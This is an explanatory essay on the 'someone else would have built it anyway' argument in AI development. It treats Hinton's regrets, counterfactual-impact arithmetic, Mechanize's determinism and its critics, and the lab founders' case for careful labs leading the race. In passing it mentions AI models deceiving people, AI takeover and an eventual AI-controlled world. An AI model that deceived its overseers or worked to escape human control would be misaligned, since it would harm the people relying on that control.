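# The argument that someone else would have built it anyway: replaceability and AI development

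## What the argument says and where it is used

The replaceability argument is the claim that an act made little difference because someone else would otherwise have done much the same. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) often give this argument when discussing the dangers of what they have built. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks (software loosely modelled on the brain) underlies today's chatbots, gave it in an interview that the New York Times published on 1 May 2023, as he was leaving Google. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) quotes him as saying that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have."

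Written out in steps, the excuse runs like this:

1. If I had not acted, someone else would have.
2. Their act would have been much the same as mine, and would have come soon enough.
3. The only thing that matters about an act is the difference it made.
4. So my act matters little.

The claims about what someone else would have done are empirical. Relevant evidence includes how many people applied for the job, what rival companies were already working on, and how long others took to reach the same result. This evidence is always indirect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the act. The claim that only the difference matters is moral, and facts about rivals do not bear on it. Someone who thinks it wrong to do harm even when another person stands ready to do it will reject the conclusion however many replacements are available.

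It is easy to slide from the empirical claims to the moral one. The empirical premises, if true, show that an act had little effect, but concluding that the person who did it need not feel guilty also requires the moral premise. Hinton moved from one to the other in December 2025, when Jany Hejuan Zhao, the founder of the media company NextFin.AI, asked whether he had regrets. According to the transcript in Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said that without him things "might have been delayed a week or two", that plenty of others were working on similar ideas, and that he therefore did not feel that guilty.

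Hinton gave a second defence in the same interview, and *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025) gives it more prominence. He said that when he did the work, he expected AI to be mainly good and was not very aware of the risks. This defence rests on ignorance rather than replaceability. It would hold even if nobody else could have done what he did, while the replaceability argument is supposed to hold even for someone who foresaw everything. A person who joins a frontier AI company today (one that trains the most capable general AI models of its time) has heard the warnings, many of them from Hinton, and can hardly plead ignorance, so their defence has to rely more on replaceability.

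### Gross contribution and counterfactual impact

The usual illustration is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. It comes from *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, an essay by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The surgeon's gross contribution, meaning what she does directly, is 100 lives saved. But if she had turned the post down, the hospital would probably have hired another surgeon, who would have saved many of the same patients. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without her.

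How far apart those two figures lie depends on the replacement share, the fraction of a gross contribution that others would have supplied anyway, from 0 (none) to 1 (all):

counterfactual impact = gross contribution × (1 − replacement share)

| Replacement share | Lives others would have saved | Surgeon's counterfactual impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 |
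| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Only the bottom row gives the conclusion that people usually want from the argument. The rows above it show that the surgeon's impact is smaller than it looks, which is a much weaker claim. 80,000 Hours stresses that half of a large benefit or harm is still large.

The lower rows also show how much precision the argument requires. Moving the replacement share from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the surgeon's impact by a factor of ten. It is hard to see what anyone could learn about a hospital's other applicants that would distinguish the two figures, and in ordinary speech people would describe both as "someone else would have done nearly all of it". The difference hardly matters unless the stakes are large. If a piece of work contributed to an accident that killed a million people, a replacement share of 0.99 would still leave 10,000 deaths attributable to that work.

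Saying that someone else "would have" done the work also leaves out how likely that was. Suppose the hospital has a four in five chance of finding an equally good surgeon and a one in five chance of finding nobody. Most likely, she makes no difference. But her expected impact is 20 lives (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100), which someone who considers only the most likely outcome would count as zero.

The figure can also be negative. If the surgeon who missed out on the job would have saved 105 patients, then five fewer patients were saved because the other surgeon took it (100 − 105 = −5). The formula can't show this, because the replacement share stops at 1 and the result therefore stops at zero, so one has to subtract directly. Likewise, a person who takes a harmful job and does less harm than the next applicant would have done has, on this accounting, done some good.

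### The acts, and what would have gone elsewhere

People in AI most often use the argument to defend founding a lab, releasing a model or taking a job. The word "replaceable" refers to something different in each case.

The case closest to the surgeon's is taking an open job at an AI company that already exists. The claim is that the next applicant would do the same work. The alternative is fairly concrete in this case, because an employer can often name the runner-up.

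People who apply the argument to a model's release claim that a rival company would soon have released one about as good. The question is how soon that replacement would have arrived and on what terms, for example whether anyone could have downloaded it or it would have been available only through its developer's own service.

Founding a lab is the hardest case to judge. A founder gathers money and people around a plan, and the claim is that the money and people would otherwise have gone to other labs and produced much the same research there. Employers have lists of other applicants for a job, but there is no such list of the labs that someone would have founded instead. One version of the argument can also be true when another is false, since an engineer may be entirely replaceable at a company that would never have existed without its founder.

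Underneath all three acts are claims about capital, talent and ideas, and these behave differently when the act does not take place.

Capital that one AI lab doesn't receive can go to a rival or leave AI altogether, since an investor who liked one founder may not have wanted to back another. Writers on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money, raise the same question about charity. They ask whether another donor would have filled a funding gap, and whether the person a fundraiser persuaded would have given anyway.

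Proponents of the argument tend to underestimate how many options researchers have. A researcher whom a new lab does not hire may join a competitor, stay at a university or do something unrelated. Hiring her adds to the total work in the field if she would otherwise have stayed out of it, but only moves her work from one lab to another if she would have joined a competitor.

Two labs can use the same idea at once, unlike a dollar or a researcher. So when people say that an idea would have turned up elsewhere, they mean that someone else would have found it independently. Whether that is true depends on how many others were looking and how close they were.

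People also apply the argument to whole countries. According to the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, Hinton said in 2023 that if everybody in the United States stopped, China would simply get a big lead. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, thinks that every main argument for joining the race comes down to the fear that someone else will build the thing first. He calls the argument nonsense, though he doesn't dispute its empirical premises. He says that no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order, so being second is less dangerous than it sounds. Caudron is responding to the argument as a reason to build, whereas Hinton's "normal excuse" is a defense of something already done and doesn't depend on who would be the worse owner.

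### Whether, when, by whom and how

The claim that someone else would have built it conflates four questions: whether others would have built it at all, when they would have done so, who they would have been, and how they would have gone about it, with what precautions and for what purpose. People often treat a confident yes to the first question as an answer to the other three.

Suppose the surgeon's 100 operations are a year's work, and that without her the hospital would have taken three months to find somebody just as good. During those three months, 25 patients would have needed an operation. If none of them could have waited, her counterfactual impact is 25 lives. If all of them could have waited safely, she brought their operations forward but saved no extra lives. Making something happen earlier than it otherwise would have is called hastening, and its value depends entirely on what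 happens in the interval.

Hinton has separately addressed whether AI would have been developed without him and how much later. The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’* reports that he told BBC Newsnight AI "would have been developed without me". He told Zhao the delay would have been a week or two, and contrasted this with Newton and Einstein, whose absence he thinks would have held things up a great deal.

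A week or two may be too short an estimate, because there were few possible replacements. In the interview with Zhao, Hinton guessed that perhaps a hundred people in the world were working on such ideas twenty or forty years ago. He added that each of them therefore had a reasonable chance of finding a good one, whereas one person's chance is slight now that hundreds of thousands are searching. If so, losing one researcher should have delayed progress more then than it would today, which fits poorly with Hinton's modesty. Researchers in the wider field were also unlikely to take up the work. MIT Technology Review's *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he’s now scared of the tech* (2023) recalls that neural networks were a joke in the 1980s, when most researchers thought intelligence meant manipulating symbols by rule.

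Hinton does get some support from the history of backpropagation, the procedure by which nearly all neural networks now learn. He and two colleagues proposed it in the 1980s, but MIT Technology Review dates its real impact to the 2010s. Hinton says people took a long time to see that networks had to be huge to work well. If lack of scale held the field back, the idea could have come some years later without delaying the first good chatbot by much. Hinton could therefore be wrong about how soon others would have had the idea but roughly right about when the technology would have arrived. His estimate is still a guess, and he has a reason to want the number to be small.

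Even a short delay is worth something if people would have used it well. Hinton told Zhao he regrets that AI is coming faster than he expected and that there may not be time to work out how to live with it. On that view, the date AI arrives matters a good deal, and any speedup from his own work is one of the things he should most want to count.

He told Zhao that Google had working chatbots before anyone else but kept them from the public, partly to protect its search business. He thought withholding them was fairly responsible. According to Prakash, in 2023 he also expected Google to be a lot more careful than Microsoft. By his account, then, companies with similar technology at about the same time handled it differently. Anyone who agrees cannot also assume that a substitute's act would have been "much the same". The technology may have been coming anyway, even on the same date, but how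 it reached the public depended on who built it.

Hinton can make this excuse without believing that AI was a good idea. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* takes its title from his remark to the Guardian. A technology might be a mistake for everyone collectively even though the absence of any one contributor would have changed almost nothing.

### Credit shrinks along with blame

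The arithmetic is the same whether the gross contribution is good or bad, and the argument first became popular as a way of showing that good deeds make less difference than they seem to. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declines, someone slightly less able takes the post and saves nine. By taking the job, Sophie saves only one additional life a week, which makes the replacement share 0.9.

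MacAskill argued that Sophie would do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away much of her salary than by working for a charity, and replaceability was one of his four reasons. He guessed that her donations could pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective, and that half the good she would do in a charity job would have happened without her. Together, these guesses imply that she would make 40 times as much difference by donating: a factor of two for the number of workers, ten for cost-effectiveness, and only two for replaceability.

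Later in the paper, MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie became an engineer at a petrochemical company, she would make others worse off only to the extent that the company emitted more carbon dioxide with her than with whoever would have had the job instead. He thinks it unlikely that the company would emit more, so the reasoning that removed most of the charity worker's credit also removes the engineer's blame.

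People find it tempting to apply the discount to the harm they do but not to the good. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, describes how people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do, while treating responsibility for harm as shared and therefore less weighty. Suppose an employee of a frontier AI company does 10 units of harm in a year by speeding up the development of more powerful models, and 10 units of good through safety research. If she reasons that others would have done 90 per cent of the harmful work anyway, but counts her safety work in full, she gets 9 units of net good (10 − 1). If she discounts both at the same rate, the net is zero.

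The rates may differ. MacAskill thinks that Sophie's donations are barely replaceable, because the typical person in a lucrative job gives away very little, and something similar could be true of a safety researcher whose approach nobody else is pursuing. But that is a further empirical claim, and anyone who relies on it should provide evidence. 80,000 Hours, which has withdrawn the simple version of the argument that it sometimes gave in its early days, describes errors in both directions. Some people dismiss the harm of a job because someone else would take it, and others conclude for the same reason that they would achieve nothing at an excellent charity.

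Hinton is consistent about this. The year after he won a Nobel Prize, he told Zhao that the media love a story in which one person did something, and that in science such stories are nearly always nonsense.

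## The view that advanced AI would be built whoever refrained

Hinton's excuse depended on other researchers working on similar ideas at the time. A broader version holds that advanced AI will arrive whoever declines to work on it, so a person who builds it doesn't have to identify who else would have done so. This version is based on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies adapt to it rather than choose it.

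The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, make the fullest recent case for applying this view to AI. The company trains AI agents to write software, according to Dina (2026) in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. *You Better Mechanize* describes it as a pivot from the founders' earlier work at Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, the founders (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) defend building agents that take over whole jobs rather than tools that help people do them. Their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers.

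### From prerequisites to inevitability

The argument starts from the fact that inventions have prerequisites. Nobody could have invented the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues picture all technologies as a tree of these dependencies, which people discover rather than design. They think people everywhere climb it in much the same way. Their evidence is that inventors often reach the same result independently, as two men did in 1886 when they found the modern process for smelting aluminium an ocean apart, and that the Aztecs and the Spanish both developed irrigation, street grids and bureaucracies without any contact. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution and that somebody finds it soon after it becomes possible.

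Barnett and colleagues argue that societies can hold back a technology if something else does nearly the same job at nearly the same price, but not for long if it gives quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages that nothing else gives. They count AI as the second kind because a machine could in principle perform any task, and a country that abstained would fall far behind. They also expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that the only choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

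Luke Drago replied three weeks later in *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025), which compares the founders' view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before anyone is born. Drago has a commercial stake of his own, since he co-founded a company that wants to build AI models loyal to individual users. He accepts that inventions have prerequisites, but objects that prerequisites limit what people can build next and don't determine which of the possible things they will build. New defences against cyberattacks, for example, don't have to wait for new methods of attack.

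He also discusses one of the founders' examples, the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built long paved roads. The Incas loaded goods onto llamas' backs and never hitched the animals to carts. If wheeled transport was the efficient solution, whole civilisations went without it for centuries. A determinist can answer that it did reach Mexico in the end, but Drago calls this answer unfalsifiable, since any missing invention might still turn up. He is right if the claim is only that inventions arrive eventually. But the founders also say that inventions come soon after they become possible, and the wheel is evidence against that. It is weaker evidence about AI, because several rich companies are searching for the same thing and watching each other closely.

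Scholars of technology mostly reject technological determinism. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, they think that societies shape their technologies, while almost every influential American who speaks about AI describes it as out of control. But a scholar can reject determinism as a theory of history and still believe that a rival would have matched a given AI lab within six months.

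### The evidence from GPT-4

The essay's only evidence about AI itself comes from the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Barnett and colleagues infer from it that enough computing power to train a GPT-4-level model first became available around 2020, before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

A gap of only two years suggests that computing power was one of the last things missing, and that somebody was ready to use it once it was available. This fits Hinton's account, in which backpropagation had to wait decades for networks to become big enough.

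But it took two years in a world with OpenAI. Whether OpenAI was replaceable depends on how long the next company would have taken if OpenAI had never existed. Suppose that company would have trained an equivalent model in 2025. The gap after 2020 would then have been five years, which is still quick for most inventions, and OpenAI would have brought the model forward by three years. So the founders' claim that inventions follow quickly could be true even if one company made a large difference to the date. The time rivals actually took to catch up doesn't settle the question, because they already knew from GPT-4 that the approach worked.

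GPT-4 is also a case where the invention happened. To test whether inventions generally follow soon after their prerequisites, one would have to include the things that became possible but that nobody built, which are much harder to list.

Drago sees the same history as a series of choices. Google chose to publish its paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, although he thinks keeping it secret would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit, with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. It then released ChatGPT, which most people at the company did not expect to succeed, and the investment boom followed. He concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer, and points out that experts' estimates of how long it will take have shrunk tenfold since 2020.

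The shrinking estimates are poor evidence for this. Experts may have revised them because they learned how well large models work, and they would have learned that from whichever company built one first. Drago shows that particular people made decisions that mattered at the time, but not that nobody else would have made similar ones a little later. Neither he nor the founders estimate how long the next company would have taken.

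### Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and cloning

Barnett and colleagues discuss two technologies that people held back. They say the United States nearly ended nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams could do the same job. They admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that it would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. They think nuclear weapons are a better guide to AI, because no conventional weapon comes close to them in power and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

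If substitutes explain the decline of nuclear power, it matters whether advanced AI has one. Drago thinks that people could create one. Governments and investors funded renewable energy long before it became competitive with fossil fuels, and he wants the same support for AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. He thinks this support has to come soon, because people who have lost their incomes to automation can't afford tools that would keep them in work. Mechanize's founders would reply that a human worker will always be the bottleneck. Drago admits that he can't guarantee his approach would work, but adds that Mechanize can't guarantee it would fail.

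The history of nuclear weapons supports the claim that someone would have built them whoever refrained, but it is much weaker evidence that restraint achieves nothing. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, stockpiles are far below their Cold War peak, and no country has used one in war since 1945. If AI followed the same pattern, it would still be built, but governments would have considerable influence over who had it and how they used it.

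People have refrained from cloning for a generation, which may be too short to show that humanity can give up a technology for good. But someone deciding whether to join an AI company doesn't need to know whether restraint would last forever. Many people who worry about advanced AI would be delighted to see it held back for even half a generation.

Barnett and colleagues give three more examples of failed control. Catholic monarchies tried to license and censor the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and in the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, an effort that collapsed within five years. In all three, the technology already existed when the authorities tried to contain it, so the examples show how hard it is to stop people copying something that works. The founder of a leading lab faces a different question, which is whether someone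 else would have invented the technology if the original inventor had not.

Drago objects more generally that the founders narrow their claim when discussing these cases. They first say that technologies appear almost spontaneously once conditions allow, and later say this only of technologies that give a decisive advantage. Any technology that people successfully held back can then always be classed as not decisive. This criticism is fair if people judge decisiveness afterwards. The claim would be testable if its defenders said in advance which technologies were decisive and how soon each would arrive, but Barnett and colleagues give no date for full automation.

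They also concede that, although humanity seems unable to give up a transformative technology entirely, "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but never stop it from reaching the bottom. This concession matters more for replaceability than any of the examples. They claim that advanced AI will come, but leave open when and under what rules.

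*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, challenges the image by pointing out that plenty of water sits high up in mountain lakes, and that some has been frozen for over a million years. The writer also argues that even if an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about matters. The American colonies, Canada, Australia and India were all going to leave the British Empire sooner or later. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Someone who believes firmly in the power of technology can therefore still think it matters who builds AI and how.

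### Whether inevitability makes a builder replaceable

Even if the founders are right that full automation will come eventually, a person who helps to build it may still affect when it comes. A poisoner can't defend himself by saying that his victim would have died eventually, because he made the death come sooner. Similarly, full automation could be certain to come at some point even if nobody would take a particular builder's place this decade.

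A person or company can be replaceable even if the technology is not inevitable. Others may carry on when one of them drops out, even though everybody acting together could prevent the technology from being built. For example, an engineer might be easy to replace at a company whose whole line of research a treaty could have stopped. Her defence would then rest on the fact that other people had applied for her job, and claims about inevitability would add nothing to it.

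Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the inevitability argument in *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), an essay about styles of argument that people can use to justify whatever they have already decided to do. In a passage quoted in Nick R.J.'s *More on Inevitability* (2025), he says that believers in inevitability imagine an "infinitely liquid market" in which somebody always steps into an empty role. He thinks AI is the opposite, since a few people and businesses make much of the progress and the field would slow noticeably if one of them stopped. Drago makes a similar point about talent, citing Meta's reported offer of a billion dollars to a single researcher, who turned it down.

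Neither of them estimates the size of the slowdown. Meta's offer shows how much the company thought it would gain by employing that researcher, and perhaps by keeping him from its competitors, but not how much later AI would arrive if he retired. Still, offers of that size are hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers are interchangeable.

Buterin has two other objections. The first is that one company's refusal can set an example, which may influence others even if nobody follows at once. The second is that Mechanize has more than two options, since it could shut down or turn to forms of partial automation that keep people involved for longer. The usual calculation leaves out the effect of setting an example because it holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. Yet some of the people who would step in are building AI because they think others will, so the prediction that others will build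 it is partly self-fulfilling.

Other critics say that the founders treat humanity's poor record of coordination as permanent, when institutions for making decisions together might improve. This is a gap in the argument, but it matters only if those institutions improve soon enough to slow the development of advanced AI.

### Whether the call to accelerate is consistent

Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is inevitable and also desirable, and that people should therefore speed it up. They expect it to bring vast material abundance and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. Drago finds it odd to recruit people for something inevitable, writing, "If you truly believe your cause is inevitable, you won’t need to do anything." He points out that Marx thought revolution was a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to start one, and that Calvin preached to people whose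 fate he believed God had already decided.

The founders' position can be read as consistent, because something can be certain to happen and still happen sooner if people work hard at it. They say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order and in the same way, but they don't say at the same time.

This consistent position, however, gives them no replaceability defence. If an engineer who joins Mechanize does not bring automation forward, her work does not help the people whom earlier cures would save, and the founders lose their main reason for hiring her. If she does bring it forward, she has made a difference, and she has to count the harms of an earlier date as well as the benefits. *Water Above the Ocean* names one of those harms: society has less time to prepare. Drago points to another by quoting Barnett, who guessed earlier in 2025 that there was a one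 in three chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years. Mechanize expects redistribution to make up for lost wages. That may be right, but it is a claim about whether automation is good, and showing that automation is inevitable does not support it.

In his later writing, Barnett seems to accept that people can change when advanced AI arrives, although *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) does not answer Drago. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

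Rough arithmetic shows why he treats the two cases differently. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If ten years of delay would lead to a billion deaths, one year would lead to about 100 million. Delaying one year to cut the risk by ten points would therefore prevent eight times as many deaths as it caused. Delaying ten years to cut the risk by one point would cause about twelve times as many deaths as it prevented. The break-even point is a reduction of 1.25 percentage points for each year of delay. This counts only people alive today and assumes that AI would in fact prevent the deaths attributed to delay. The calculation also makes sense only if someone can affect when advanced AI arrives.

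Barnett defends acceleration in the same way in comments on the EA Forum, without saying that others would do the work anyway. He writes that advanced AI could spare members of his own family death or serious illness if it came sooner, and that he finds speeding it up morally acceptable as long as adequate safety measures are in place.

Barnett returns to inevitability when he considers the very long run. Critics of acceleration say that a delay could protect the whole future of humanity, and he replies that it may only postpone a transition to an AI-controlled world that would happen regardless. One commenter, Denkenberger, objected that this treats the eventual loss of human control as certain. He argued that if there is even a one per cent chance that humans would keep control, the stakes are still astronomical for anyone who thinks the future would go much better under humans. Barnett's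 reply works only if the transition is almost certain, and examples such as the printing press can't show that it is.

Google's reported deal with Mechanize gives some idea of how replaceable it thought the company's staff were. According to Dina, Google was in talks in August 2026 over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, or more than $40 million for each of Mechanize's roughly 35 people. By September, the Chinese portal 新浪网 was reporting in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) that Google had completed the deal to hire Mechanize's talent and that Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, since August. Google would hardly have discussed such a sum if it could have got the same work elsewhere just as quickly. But a lead of a few months over competitors can be worth billions to one company even if it barely changes when the industry as a whole reaches the same capabilities.

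## The view that careful people should build it because others will

Mechanize's founders want full automation to come sooner. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier AI companies, also assumed that others would build advanced AI anyway, but they feared it could be catastrophic. They concluded that people who take the danger seriously should build it themselves, and preferably be ahead of other developers when it arrives.

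### How the labs have put it

Sam Altman made the argument to Elon Musk in an email of 25 May 2015, about half a year before they and others launched OpenAI. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints it. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes more of his plan, which was a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, with many of the top 50 or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn something like start-up pay.

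Even if nobody can stop AI, his conclusion follows only if Google would handle it worse than the new lab would, and the new lab would not make things worse by joining in.

Altman did make plans for how the lab would behave. In June 2015 emails, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed holding back a letter about regulation until the lab was under way, so that he could present it as the thoughts of someone building AI. In emails from that November, published by OpenAI, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

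OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015. Fortune (2015) reported that day that OpenAI's creators were apparently worried about commercial interests guiding so much AI research. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that nobody could easily predict when human-level AI would come within reach. It said that the world would then need a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", and that it hoped to become that institution.

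Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, still makes the argument openly. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that it is developing what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this a "calculated bet". "If powerful AI is coming regardless", the company believes, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

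The constitution states the premise as a conditional, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asserted it outright the same month in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered the essay on 26 January. Amodei wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, and that "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He added that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

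*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), the latest version of this view, puts less weight on inevitability and more on how people build AI. Amodei argues that the odds of disaster depend on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and he rejects the idea that building it means rolling dice with fixed odds. With "a sizable number of actors" able to build it, he thinks it matters enormously how they do so. He claims that a company that built AI carefully, and led others to do the same, could make the overall risk lower than if that company did not exist. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

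### Replaceable in timing, irreplaceable in conduct

The founder of a careful lab applies the replaceability argument to the arrival of advanced AI but not to its careful handling, putting the replacement share close to 1 for the first and close to 0 for the second. The founder believes the technology would have arrived at about the same time without the lab, and so takes little blame for its arrival. But the founder also believes that whoever led instead would have been more reckless, and so takes a good deal of credit for the lab's precautions.

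Both claims can be true, though together they may look like special pleading. When a model arrives may depend mostly on chips and demand, over which a single lab has little control, while each lab has a lot of control over its own safety testing. Suppose three companies are waiting for the same new generation of chips, and each could train a certain model within a month of getting them. If one dropped out, the model would arrive a few weeks later at most. But if only one of the three would test it properly before release, it matters a great deal which finishes first. Amodei described a similar situation in January. He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that whoever succeeded could make trillions of dollars a year.

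The two claims come into conflict when the lab has to take the lead in order to do its good. A lab leads by building things before its rivals do. Suppose its rivals would reach some dangerous capability in January 2028, and the careful lab gets there in July 2027. If it releases its model at once, the world gets the capability six months early and the rivals learn that the approach works. If it spends the six months on safety tests and keeps quiet about the result, it hardly changes the date at all. It can't use the same six months for both caution and sales. (This assumes that the lab has not slowed its rivals down by hiring researchers they would otherwise have had.)

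A lab that needs money will find it hard to use its whole lead for caution. Anthropic describes commercial success as central to its mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its lead many times for the sake of its mission. He also concedes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

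That sentence doesn't contradict what he wrote in January, since "nearly as fast" leaves room for some acceleration. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology untenable, and hoped only for a slight moderation, which would be feasible for democratic countries if they denied chips to autocracies. But by September he was calling on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that one or two extra years spent on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If he is right, a lab that shortens the time available does serious harm.

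Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, a lab that brought the models of 2023 forward by a year did little damage, provided that the later stages also came a year earlier and lasted as long as before. But probably no one can speed up only the harmless years, because impressive early models attract investors and competitors, whose money then speeds up the stage at which Amodei would like more time.

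### When founding a lab lowers the risk

A founder has to weigh the benefit of better conduct against the cost of an earlier date and a fiercer race. Let *s* be the chance that the founder displaces a worse leader, *d* the fall in the chance of disaster if so, and *h* the added chance of disaster from hastening and rivalry. Founding the lab lowers the overall risk only if

s × d > h

Suppose, for illustration, that s = 0.2 and d = 0.05. The expected benefit is then 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so founding the lab helps only if h is below 0.01, or one percentage point.

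Across 1,000 hypothetical worlds where the founder goes ahead, the new lab displaces a worse leader in 200, which prevents 10 disasters (200 × 0.05). It speeds up the race in all 1,000, whether or not it leads. If h is 0.005, the speedup causes 5 disasters, and founding the lab was a good idea. If h is 0.02, it causes 20, and the founder has made things worse despite being more careful than everyone else.

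The result is very sensitive to the inputs, as these equally invented cases show:

| Case | s | d | Founding helps only if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Other careful labs will probably lead anyway | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| The new lab is only slightly safer than its rivals | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| The rival leader would be extremely dangerous | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

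Nobody can measure any of the three quantities directly, but the condition helps to locate disagreements, many of which concern d. The value of d is small if advanced AI is easy to make safe, because a careless leader will probably manage it too, and also if it is so hard that even the most careful company would fail. The case for founding a lab is strongest between these extremes, where disaster is likely under a careless leader but avoidable under a careful one. Amodei appears to think this is our situation, since he says that the right choices can make the risks very small.

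A founder applying this condition can't treat s and h as separate, because the money and effort that make a lab more likely to lead usually speed up the field too. Suppose a modest lab that stays behind the leaders has a 2 per cent chance of displacing a worse one and adds 0.0005 to the chance of disaster. With d at 0.05, its expected benefit is 0.001, twice the harm. Its founder then raises far more money, which increases s to 0.2 and the benefit to 0.01, and also increases h to 0.015. The lab is now ten times more likely to lead, but the harm exceeds the benefit, so its existence makes disaster more likely.

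### Each careful lab is another competitor

Altman's email was about keeping Google from building advanced AI first. Anyone who finds the existing labs too careless can use the same argument to start another, and critics point to the labs that followed. OpenAI was the careful alternative to Google, and Anthropic then set out to be a careful developer in a field that included OpenAI. Musk had hoped that OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google, according to Fortune (2023), but he left after a few years and later started his own lab, xAI. Hagy (2023) describes Musk and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity, and as racing each other to build a safe superintelligence for that reason.

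The argument gets weaker each time, though. A new lab adds to the race but achieves little by overtaking a lab that is just as careful, so the benefit depends on its chance of displacing a worse leader. If careful labs already have a 60 per cent chance of leading, a newcomer with a 20 per cent chance of taking first place from whoever would have held it has only an 8 per cent chance of displacing a careless leader (0.2 × 0.4, the 0.08 in the table).

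A founder can reply that s is still high because the earlier labs turned out not to be so careful. But this casts doubt on d, because the people who started those labs also expected to behave well. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a new lab stays careful and lowers the risk by 0.05 when it leads, and a 30 per cent chance that competition changes it and it raises the risk by 0.05. The expected value of d drops to 0.02, and with s at 0.2, the founder's argument holds only if h is no more than 0.004.

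Outsiders who wanted OpenAI to succeed had doubts from the beginning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the lab on the day it launched. MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) expressed optimism that OpenAI would produce promising alignment research as well as more capable AI. In a note added in November 2021, the writer admits that this was misleading. The writer had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism", and had meant to describe OpenAI as mainly a capabilities organisation that might also do a good amount of alignment work.

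Many people consider starting a lab, and the ones who go ahead will tend to be those with the highest opinion of their own chances and judgement. Because of this selection effect, the estimates of s and d made by the people who act will probably be too high, even if the whole group's estimates are right on average.

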